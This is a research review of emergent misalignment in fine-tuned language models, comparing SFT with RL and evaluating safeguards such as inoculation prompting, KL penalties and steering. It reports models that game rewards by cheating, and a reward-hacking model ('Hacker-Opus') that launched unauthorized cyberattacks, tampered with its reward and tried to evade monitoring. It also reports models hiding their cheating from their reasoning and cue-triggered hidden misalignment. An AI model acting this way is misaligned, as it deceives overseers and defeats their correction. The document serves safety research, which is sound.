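Every chat contains formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. According to the piggyback hypothesis, proposed in 2026, fine-tuning ties the trained behaviour to these tokens, so it also appears on unrelated prompts that contain them. In Ren and Sutherland's formula, the shared tokens would make the kernel between two prompts large even when their subjects are unrelated.

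A language model processes tokens from left to right, so its activations at an opening marker can't depend on a question that comes later. Any change fine-tuning makes to those activations will be the same for every question that follows the same opening. The marker for the assistant's turn comes after the question, so the activations there can combine the trained behaviour with information about the question's subject.

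A token-level regulariser could test the hypothesis by penalising changes at the formatting tokens and leaving the others free. One possible form is

$$L' = L + \lambda \sum_{t \in T} \left\|h_t - h_t^{(0)}\right\|^2$$

where $T$ is the set of formatting tokens, $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ during training and $h_t^{(0)}$ is the original model's activation at the same token. The hypothesis predicts that the spread will shrink while the model still learns its task, and that an equal penalty on ordinary prompt tokens will do much less. If misalignment spread just as far with the formatting tokens held in place, that would count strongly against it.

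Zhang and colleagues' strong result at the last prompt token would fit the hypothesis if that token is part of the chat format, but it would also fit any explanation in which the model gathers information about the prompt there. Formatting tokens alone also can't be the full explanation, because Betley and colleagues' insecure and educational datasets have the same answers and can use the same chat format, yet only the insecure one made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The hypothesis therefore needs something else, such as a persona, to explain what the tokens carry.

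### Which explanations conflict

The persona, superposition and prompt-overlap explanations can all be true at once. Fine-tuning may strengthen a persona because the persona's direction overlaps with features of the training data, and the change may then spread to other questions because the model represents them similarly to the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that models learn the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. The weaker form of erosion is also compatible with these explanations, since strengthening a bad persona and weakening the usual assistant may be the same change.

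The strong form of the erosion explanation, that misalignment is only the loss of safety training, conflicts with the persona explanation and with the helpful-only results. It is less clear whether the spread depends on persona directions or on formatting tokens. To address both disputes in one experiment, researchers could train two assistants from the same base model, one with safety data and one without, and then fine-tune both on the same bad advice. In separate runs, they would restrict changes along persona directions, at formatting tokens, or along random directions, and measure both the bad advice itself and broad misalignment.

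| If the spread depends on | Restricting persona directions | Restricting formatting tokens | Assistant without safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona directions | Stops the spread | Has little effect | Becomes misaligned |
| Formatting tokens | Has little effect | Stops the spread | Becomes misaligned |
| Loss of safety training | Has little effect | Has little effect | Gets little worse |

If both restrictions stopped the spread, the persona might take effect through the formatting tokens. Restricting the persona directions only at those tokens in a further run could test this.

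## Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on responses supplied to it. On-policy reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on responses that it has just written and that are then scored. Researchers can run both methods on copies of one model, using the same prompts, and compare copies that perform equally well on the new task. If the SFT copy has forgotten more, learning the task can't fully explain the difference, because both copies learned it.

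The two losses show what else could be responsible:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the source of the supplied responses, $\pi$ is the model in training, and the advantage $A$ is a response's score minus the average score of the model's responses to the same prompt. If a quarter of the model's answers to a question are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Unlike SFT, RL therefore trains on the model's own responses and makes those with a negative advantage less likely.

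### Equal skill, unequal forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA.

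Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method achieved. Under reinforcement learning (RL), the new skill improved while scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gains in the new skill came with clear losses on the old benchmarks, most steeply in mathematics. The trade-off was much the same for Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters when they learned chemistry through SFT.

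The SFT answers came from other models, though. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, wrote the mathematics solutions, and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones. Some of the forgetting may therefore come from learning to write like a different model.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for one quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model, averaged over prompts from the new task:

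$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[D(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

A developer can calculate this measure without any data from the old tasks. In the language models, a quadratic function of it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

For a cleaner test, the researchers trained a small network to classify pictures of clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. One SFT run labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any correct label. The runs forgot different amounts, but they all fell on one curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence,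 which now accounted for 96% of the variation.

The same measure in the opposite direction accounted for 93%, so the direction mattered little here. The sizes of the changes in weights and activations accounted for only 34–58%.

To test whether a smaller KL divergence reduces forgetting or only correlates with it, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the SFT labels that would make the network fully accurate while keeping it as close as possible to its starting point. SFT on these labels forgot even less than RL. This is good evidence, at least in the small network, that RL's advantage comes from the solution it reaches and that SFT can reach an equally good one with the right data.

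### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a question has two correct answers, one short and one long, and the starting model gives the short one 48% of the time, the long one 12% and a wrong answer 40%. Training continues until the model is right 95% of the time.

| Training | Short | Long | Wrong | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 12% | 40% | 0 |
| On-policy, ideal | 76% | 19% | 5% | 0.56 |
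| On-policy, many small steps | 87% | 8% | 5% | 0.60 |
| SFT on the long response | 5% | 90% | 5% | 1.68 |

All three trained models are equally accurate, but SFT moves the model three times as far, because it has to replace a correct habit with another one. With a mix of short and long responses in the model's own 4:1 proportion, SFT would have ended close to the ideal row. (The example stops at 95% because the divergence is infinite for a model that never gives an answer the starting model sometimes gives.)

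The ideal row follows from a proof in *RL's Razor*. Discarding the wrong answers and keeping the rest in their original proportions gives the always-correct model closest to the starting model. RL converges to this model if each round of training fits the surviving answers almost completely, but ordinary RL takes only a small step each round. In this example, the logit of each correct response rises in proportion to its current probability, so the more common response gains faster and its ratio to the rarer one goes from 4:1 to about 11:1. RL stays much closer to the starting model than SFT does, but like SFT, it can reduce the variety of responses.

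### Which ingredient of RL matters

To separate the source of the responses from the effect of pushing some down, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of responses | Raises correct answers only | Also lowers wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's current answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

The two methods in the top row forgot less and had a smaller KL divergence at the same accuracy. Negative gradients therefore don't explain RL's advantage in this experiment.

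Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then tested each model on the other tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety datasets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers used for SFT. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the larger models. A negative loss is an improvement.

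| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

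Removing GRPO's penalty on distance from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama models on IFEval. A simpler RL method without GRPO's advantage estimate learned less than GRPO but also forgot little.

KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in these results. Across the smaller models, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. After training on MMLU, for example, one version of Llama-3.2-1B had a divergence of 39 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks, while another had a higher divergence, 48, but lost only 28.9. Pooling the tasks may weaken the correlation, because divergences on Countdown reached the hundreds for SFT. Even so, a developer couldn't take a safe limit on divergence from one task and apply it to another.

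One of Chen and colleagues' controls is also hard to reconcile with the ideal-label result. In "Self-SFT", they sampled answers from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on those. By the proof in *RL's Razor*, these answers come from the fully accurate model closest to the starting model, so SFT on them should cause very little forgetting. Yet it caused a great deal, and Llama-3.2-1B ended with a divergence of 52 on IFEval, compared with 2.6 under GRPO. A likely reason is that the model trained for two epochs on at most five answers per prompt and learned those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from, whereas RL draws new answers at every step.

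### One mode or several

Chen and colleagues also ask why RL should forget less, when theory seems to predict the opposite. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal model for the task, SFT minimizes the forward KL, $D(\pi^* \| \pi)$, while RL with a penalty on distance from the starting model minimizes the reverse KL, $D(\pi \| \pi^*)$. Both measure distance from the ideal model, whereas the predictor above measures distance from the starting one. The forward KL heavily penalizes a model for missing anything the ideal model does. The reverse KL allows the model to cover only one mode, or peak, of the ideal distribution, which seems likely to cause forgetting.

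One simulation compared forgetting under RL and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) using bell curves, with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model had a single peak, it had to leave the old position to reach the new one, and RL forgot slightly more than SFT. When the model had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak under RL and 0.64 under SFT. When the model had two peaks, RL moved the second peak toward the new task and left the first largely unchanged. SFT also drew probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap with it.

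A language model can do many things, so the second case is probably the closer analogy. Even in that case, RL began to cause forgetting when the new task was further from anything the model already did. The SFT result also depends on the learning rate, because SFT at the lower rate used for RL failed to teach the model the new peak.

### How correct answers in a new style can cause errors

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, a paper dated October 1, offer a more specific mechanism. They study a linear model that chooses between two meanings, each of which it can express in several styles. "4" and "four", for instance, have one meaning in two styles. For a prompt vector $x$, the score of expression $a$ has two parts:

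$$s_a(x) = \langle \alpha_{c(a)}, x \rangle + \langle \beta_a, x \rangle$$

Expressions with the same meaning share the vector $\alpha_{c(a)}$, and $\beta_a$ is expression $a$'s deviation from it. The model outputs the expression with the highest score. Suppose that on an old prompt the right meaning scores 1.0 in every style and the wrong meaning scores 0.5. New training raises the score of one style of the wrong meaning by 0.8 and lowers the others, so the average across all its styles stays at 0.5. The best wrong expression now scores 1.3, so the model gives a wrong answer, even if every example in the new training data was correct.

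Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen under SFT when the teacher prefers one style more strongly for one meaning than for the other, and the new prompts have a nonzero average. RL rewards only meaning, so a model that starts with no preference between styles never acquires one and makes no errors. In simulations of eight consecutive tasks, the gap disappeared when the teachers had no preferred style and each step averaged over many prompts.

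The proof covers only a limited period of training, and SFT's errors eventually disappear if the steps are small enough. The assumption about the starting point is a bigger limitation. Real models are much more likely to use some styles than others, and in the proof's setup RL changes each expression's score in proportion to its current probability. RL would therefore strengthen an existing bias, as it did with the short response in the worked example.

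If refusing and complying behave like the two meanings, training on harmless data in a strong new style could weaken refusals this way. This would need to be tested in a language model.

### Forgetting in SFT, then recovery under RL

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) trained models with SFT and then RL on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. A second test counted them as 11, 12 and 13 to see whether the models had learned arithmetic or only the training rules.

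Accuracy under the changed rules peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the training rules kept rising. The loss on held-out games also kept improving, so it did not reveal the decline. RL recovered some of the lost accuracy but generally did not exceed the early peak. It helped only when started from checkpoints 420 to 1,200, where the model was right roughly 40–80% of the time and so produced a useful mixture of successes and failures for RL to learn from.

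Jin and colleagues also trained two Qwen models on reasoning examples and then used RL on mathematics, with a safety benchmark among the tests. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 74.5 at its early peak to 70.1 after SFT, then rose to 72.9 after RL. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 65.9, 59.6 and 62.5. RL on mathematics recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss in safety in the larger model and nearly half in the smaller one, without any reward for safety. But they picked the early-peak checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which may exaggerate the fall.

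### Does less forgetting mean a safer model?

*RL's Razor* does not test refusals. Chen and colleagues tested safety, but their main results average it with mathematics and other skills. The two papers therefore support only the general expectation that a model that changes less will keep more of its safety training.

Two models can move equally far from their starting points in fine-tuning, as measured by KL divergence, and still lose different amounts of safety. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tracked a safety reward during fine-tuning of Mistral and Qwen models on Alpaca. How much the reward fell as the divergence grew depended on a setting in the earlier safety training.

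A training method that preserves a model's existing behaviour will also preserve harmful behaviour. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was edited to stop it refusing and then trained further. SFT on general instructions largely restored the refusals, while RL from human feedback left the edit's effect in place, even though its reward model gave harmful answers low scores. The comparison is uneven because about 0.1% of the SFT answers were explicit refusals and SFT ran for 1,024 steps, against about 420 for RL. Still, the result shows that a developer who starts RL with a compromised model can't assume that the training will repair it.

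RL may be better than SFT at teaching safety in the first place. *Beyond SFT* (2025), a study of reasoning models, found that one SFT dataset improved safety but lowered scores on a hard science benchmark, while two others helped little or made safety worse. RL gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. However, the outcome of RL depends on what the reward favours. This study rewarded safe answers, whereas OpenAI's earlier o3-mini experiments rewarded bad answers and produced misalignment.

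### Misalignment from production reinforcement learning

A reward can also favour bad conduct by accident. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the coding environments that the company uses to train its models. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the researchers gave models information about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. RL on coding tasks then rewarded the cheating. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

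Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, every model learned to cheat in most runs. When information about the cheats came only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

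Misalignment was much less consistent than cheating. The highest overall rate with documents alone was 12.8%, for Olmo-7B. That figure matches a simple average of six tests, and about 11 of the 12.8 points came from one test, "Frame Colleague", on which the model misbehaved 65% of the time. The same model was misaligned 2.5% of the time on Betley and colleagues' questions. A copy trained with the cheats disabled also became slightly more misaligned, so it is less certain that cheating itself caused the misalignment in this model. The effect of cheating was clearer for Olmo-32B.

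Using a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point didn't reliably reduce misalignment. With the cheats in the prompt, Olmo-7B's overall misalignment rate was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with the largest one. In Olmo-32B, a larger penalty went with less misalignment, but the model more often left its cheating out of its written reasoning, which could make the problem harder to notice.

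*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes "Hacker-Opus", a much larger model that Anthropic has since trained to cheat, using 80 production environments with known loopholes. In simulations, it carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it remained aligned in tests without an obvious grader. Reward hacking can therefore produce severe misalignment that depends on the situation and that a set of ordinary questions might not reveal.

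Evidence about released models is more limited. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for the cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026. It found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common in successive production models, and says newer environments for RL and alignment training are a likely reason. This is a hypothesis, since successive models usually differ in many other ways. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe.

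### What carries over to SFT

The finding about on-policy data carries over best. Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each epoch and ran ordinary SFT on the correct ones. This matched or beat the accuracy of standard SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL.

In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same benefit as RL without a reward or an answer checker. They saved ten checkpoints from a standard SFT run, had each one answer the training prompts, and trained a fresh copy of the model mostly on those answers. This model kept more of its other abilities than one trained with standard SFT, but fewer than one trained with RL.

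The same paper also shows that held-out loss can be a poor guide to when to stop standard SFT. As Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on mathematics, its score on an unrelated science test fell from 66.9% to 45.2%. About two thirds of that decline came in the first 1,000 steps, while the loss on held-out mathematics problems was still improving, so a developer who waited for that loss to rise would have stopped too late to prevent most of the decline.

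In OpenAI's experiments, fine-tuning on human-written answers damaged GPT-4o less when GPT-4o had reworded them first. Closeness to the model's own writing may also explain this result. But GPT-4o wrote the bad advice in those experiments too, so familiar wording doesn't make bad content safe.

The reward-hacking results apply less directly to SFT, because a model discovers cheats through trial and error in RL, while in SFT it learns whatever its examples contain. However, the training on synthetic documents was itself supervised. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, that training made Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned before any RL, whereas Anthropic had reported no such increase. Researchers therefore need to test a model after each training stage before they attribute the result to RL.

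## Trials of training changes meant to preserve safety

A safeguard can prevent harm by stopping the model from learning. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that a learning rate of zero would stop emergent misalignment completely. A fair trial should therefore also measure how well the model learns its task. It should include prompts that resemble the training data, because some safeguards remove bad behaviour from ordinary conversations but particular cues can still trigger it.

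### Mixing in good examples

If the effects of narrow training spread because nothing in the data is inconsistent with a malicious persona, adding a few good answers on other subjects should limit the spread.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested safeguards while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. Without a safeguard, the models gave misaligned answers to general questions 18.8% of the time on average. Adding 5% of ordinary instruction data lowered this to 2.2%. The models still gave bad answers within their training field about as often (35.5% with the added data, 35.7% without), so the drop in misalignment wasn't just a result of slower learning.

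They then looked for more useful examples to add. For each candidate, they calculated the average loss per token under the aligned model and under several deliberately misaligned ones, and scored it by

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out. With the remaining top examples, misalignment fell to 1.0%. Each of these results comes from a single run, but the selected examples did better than random ones on all four datasets.

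A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to general questions can still give them often under other prompts, though. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers. With 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions at most 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With that prompt, they were still 22.3% and 31.2% at 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained at 5%. OpenAI's earlier mixing experiments, in which misalignment appeared only once three quarters of the code was insecure, may therefore have missed much of the misalignment.

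The cue for misaligned behavior can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. After training on a version in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. The model had learned from the harmless recipes when to behave well, which is reasonable because the data did follow such a rule.

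Kaczér and colleagues asked each question in three formats, so their test might detect misalignment tied to code, but it would probably miss misalignment tied to medical or legal cues.

### Leaving out high-gradient examples

If a minority of harmless examples causes most of the damage to refusals, a developer can leave those examples out. In April 2026, Bach and colleagues proposed a method that first drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average. It then computes the gradient for each remaining example and keeps the 20% of the data whose gradients are closest to the median size. They also tried keeping the examples with the smallest gradients.

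| Model | Gradients of chosen examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Smallest | 8.4% | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Middling | 10.2% | 60.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Smallest | 13.3% | 44.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Middling | 18.3% | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Smallest | 3.0% | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Middling | 6.0% | 58.1 |

The smallest gradients preserved more safety but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Ren and Sutherland's formula predicts this kind of trade-off, because an example with a small gap between the model's prediction and the target changes the model's other answers less but also teaches it less. Gradient size explains only part of the effect, since Bach and colleagues report that capping the size of each gradient didn't protect safety well enough on its own.

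For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 16.6% at baseline and 11.8% with a random selection of examples. Random selection alone gave nearly half the improvement.

The Qwen3-4B figures come from training on four tasks in sequence. If the LLaMA figures do too, the protection weakened considerably, because LLaMA's rate with middling gradients was only 4.9% after a single dataset. The method also can't do much about training data made up of insecure code or bad advice, because every example contains the unwanted behaviour.

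### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, developers train a model with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then deploy it without the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this works because the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising to the model, so training changes the model less. In Ren and Sutherland's terms, the prompt shrinks the gap between prediction and target. If it raises the probability of a target token from 0.1 to 0.8, the gap on that token falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

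Their simplest experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When tested with a neutral system prompt that asked for concise answers, a model trained with the prompt "You always respond in Spanish" answered in capitalised English 75% of the time. A model trained with a prompt asking for capitals answered in uncapitalised Spanish 96% of the time. Under a second neutral prompt, the first model answered in capitalised English only 35% of the time.

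For emergent misalignment, they used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which greatly reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned each narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the prompt reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

Not every added prompt works. One that described a code-writing model without mentioning flaws had no such effect, although it closely resembled an effective prompt. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues trained a model on responses that were both playful and brief. How strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training predicted its effect on that trait afterwards. Both results support the idea that the prompt has to account for the behaviour in the data.

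But inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt contains the right cue. Tan and colleagues brought the misalignment back with a system prompt about writing code, which their paper quotes once as "You write insecure code" and once with "secure". Dubiński and colleagues did the same in inoculated GPT-4.1 models with innocent prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". These prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code. The inoculated models had evidently learned, in part, to misbehave when given a certain kind of system prompt.

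The same team also re-examined Betley and colleagues' educational control, in which users ask for insecure code to teach a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data behaved well on plain questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, the harmless request had confined the misalignment to questions that mentioned a class, but had not entirely prevented it.

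Inoculation seems to leave less hidden misalignment when the model trains on its own writing. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the test repeated that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers under similar or opposite prompts. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

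This matters for reinforcement learning, where models normally train on their own answers. Riché and colleagues report that inoculation prompting cut the misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90% in Anthropic's production environments. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that less misalignment would remain hidden with reinforcement learning than with SFT, though some probably would.

Developers can also combine inoculation with added data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested mixing a model's reports about itself into its training data. With GPT-4.1 and the dataset of unpopular tastes, this reduced misalignment more than either ordinary added data or inoculation did, though the largest dose required 50% more training examples. Combining self-reports with inoculation also reduced the misalignment that could return when a prompt resembled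 the inoculation prompt.

### Penalties for moving away from the original model

A KL penalty adds the divergence between the model in training and the original model to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

A penalty on divergence from the original model should preserve safety without much hindering the training task if most of the harmful change is unnecessary for that task. Kaczér and colleagues computed the divergence on the training data, with a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$. General misalignment fell from 18.8% to 1.6%. Bad answers within the training field, which the model was being trained to give, also fell, from 35.7% to 19.2%, so the penalty hindered the narrow task too.

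The penalty's effect on harmless tasks varied a great deal. In one test, models had to learn arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, while models with the penalty never exceeded 1%. But on questions in Faroese, another unfamiliar task, the penalty slightly improved the score, from 41.6% to 44.6%. This may be because swapped arithmetic contradicts what the model already does, whereas answering in Faroese mostly adds to it.

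A fixed penalty also treats a dangerous example and a harmless one alike. Goel and colleagues proposed in February 2026 to vary its strength with an estimate of risk, $s_t$, between 0 and 1:

$$L_t = (1-\beta_t)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta_t\,L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

If the task loss's weight can range from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, a risk of 0.05 gives it a weight of 0.86, and a risk of 0.9 gives it a weight of 0.18. The risk estimate comes either from a probe that reads the original model's activations at the last token of the prompt or from a judge model that scores generated answers.

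Ordinary SFT on 300 harmful examples raised the five models' harmful-response rates to 96–97%. When the models were trained on the same examples with the adaptive method, the rates were 1.7–9.1%. With constrained SFT, the method Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed, which puts fixed limits on the opening tokens, they were 4.3–14.0%. The two methods were equally good for Llama-3.2-3B, but the adaptive method was clearly better for Qwen2.5-7B (5.7% against 13.7%).

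This trial is a weak test of the method's adaptive part because every training example was harmful. The risk estimate should therefore be high throughout, which makes the method much like a strong fixed penalty. A fairer test would train on a mixture of harmful and harmless data and compare the method with a fixed penalty of the same maximum strength. Goel and colleagues do report good protection when 1% to 100% of the data is harmful, along with competitive scores on Alpaca and GSM8K.

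The probe would also be of limited use against emergent misalignment. Bad-advice datasets pair harmless questions with bad answers, and a probe that reads only the prompt would probably give them a low risk score and a weak penalty. The judge could react once the model's own answers had worsened.

### Projection away from safety directions

Another approach is to find the directions in weight space that safety depends on and remove that part of each update. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new update is

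$$\Delta\theta' = \Delta\theta - VV^\top \Delta\theta$$

The objection from Springer and colleagues' curvature theory is that $V$ may go out of date during training. However, the theory's two-weight example showed that a bending path alone isn't enough to defeat projection. A 2024 method by Hsu and colleagues, which Kaczér and colleagues describe, projects each LoRA matrix of the finished update onto a direction associated with alignment, so it doesn't matter when the harmful part of the update arose.

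Projection does go wrong if the safe region itself is curved. In the second version of the example, ordinary training follows the safe curve $b = -\kappa a^2/2$ and loses almost no safety. Projection holds $b$ at zero while $a$ grows to 2, so the safety loss at $t = 2$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times \left(0 + \tfrac{0.1 \times 2^2}{2}\right)^2 = 2.0$$

The safeguard then causes the damage it was meant to prevent. Recalculating the sensitive direction at every step would solve this, but for a large model that requires estimating curvature throughout training.

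Experiments point to a more basic problem: a model can reach the same behaviour through other weights. Nadaf blocked weight updates along persona directions, and Wei and colleagues restricted changes to safety-critical weights, but neither method stopped the harm. Both failures can be explained without curvature.

### Changing activations during training

Two methods from 2025 act on activations during training and leave them alone afterwards. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), by Casademunt and colleagues, removes the directions that represent an unwanted concept, much as Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, so that training can't make use of them. Preventative steering, by Runjin Chen and colleagues, does the opposite and adds the unwanted direction to each activation $h$:

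$$h' = h + \alpha e$$

Here $e$ is a persona vector, the model's average activation over answers written under an "evil" system prompt minus its average over answers written under a helpful one. The reasoning is the same as for inoculation prompting. The added vector already pushes the model towards the bad answers, so fine-tuning needs to change the weights less to produce them, and without the vector the model should behave much as it did before fine-tuning.

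Schreiber and Goldstein report that concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) reduced misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. The method needs a sparse autoencoder for each model and a person to decide which features are unwanted. Nadaf used a similar method, removing persona directions during training, but this also stopped the model from learning its narrow task, so it matters how selective the removal is.

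In Kaczér and colleagues' trial, preventative steering had the largest effect of any method, lowering general misalignment from 18.8% to 0.8%. Bad answers within the training field fell to 22.8%. Performance on harmless supervised tasks didn't fall, and the Faroese score rose to 48.8%. But steering interfered with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, while training with steering left it at 66.0% at low strength and 38.3% at high strength. A model steered towards malice probably writes fewer good answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

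Riché and colleagues replace the vector with a small LoRA, an "inoculation adapter". They train it on the unwanted behaviour alone, freeze it while a second LoRA learns the task, and then discard it. A random adapter of the same size did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, so the protection comes from what the adapter has learned. In one test, the data taught a model to write French in a cipher, and the aim was for it to learn only the French. Inoculation prompting failed because no prompt could make the model use a cipher it had never learned, but the adapters kept the model from reliably acquiring the cipher.

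The adapter might also leave less hidden behaviour, because no user prompt can put the adapter back. Riché and colleagues tried system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. These often brought misalignment back after inoculation prompting but not after the plain adapter. An automated auditor searched for other triggers in 20 conversations per model and found none that the original model didn't also have. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence, which seems right for a search of that size. Adapters with adjustable strength kept more of the wanted behaviour but left some triggers.

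### Repair after training

A developer can also retrain a model after fine-tuning has damaged it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report that training on 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. So few examples could hardly teach a model good conduct from scratch, so most of the original behaviour must have survived the training on insecure code.

Further training on harmless data may also repair a misaligned model only superficially. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless answers. After all 10,000, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for a Python string, it still gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave none. Using Alpaca for the repair produced the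 same pattern.

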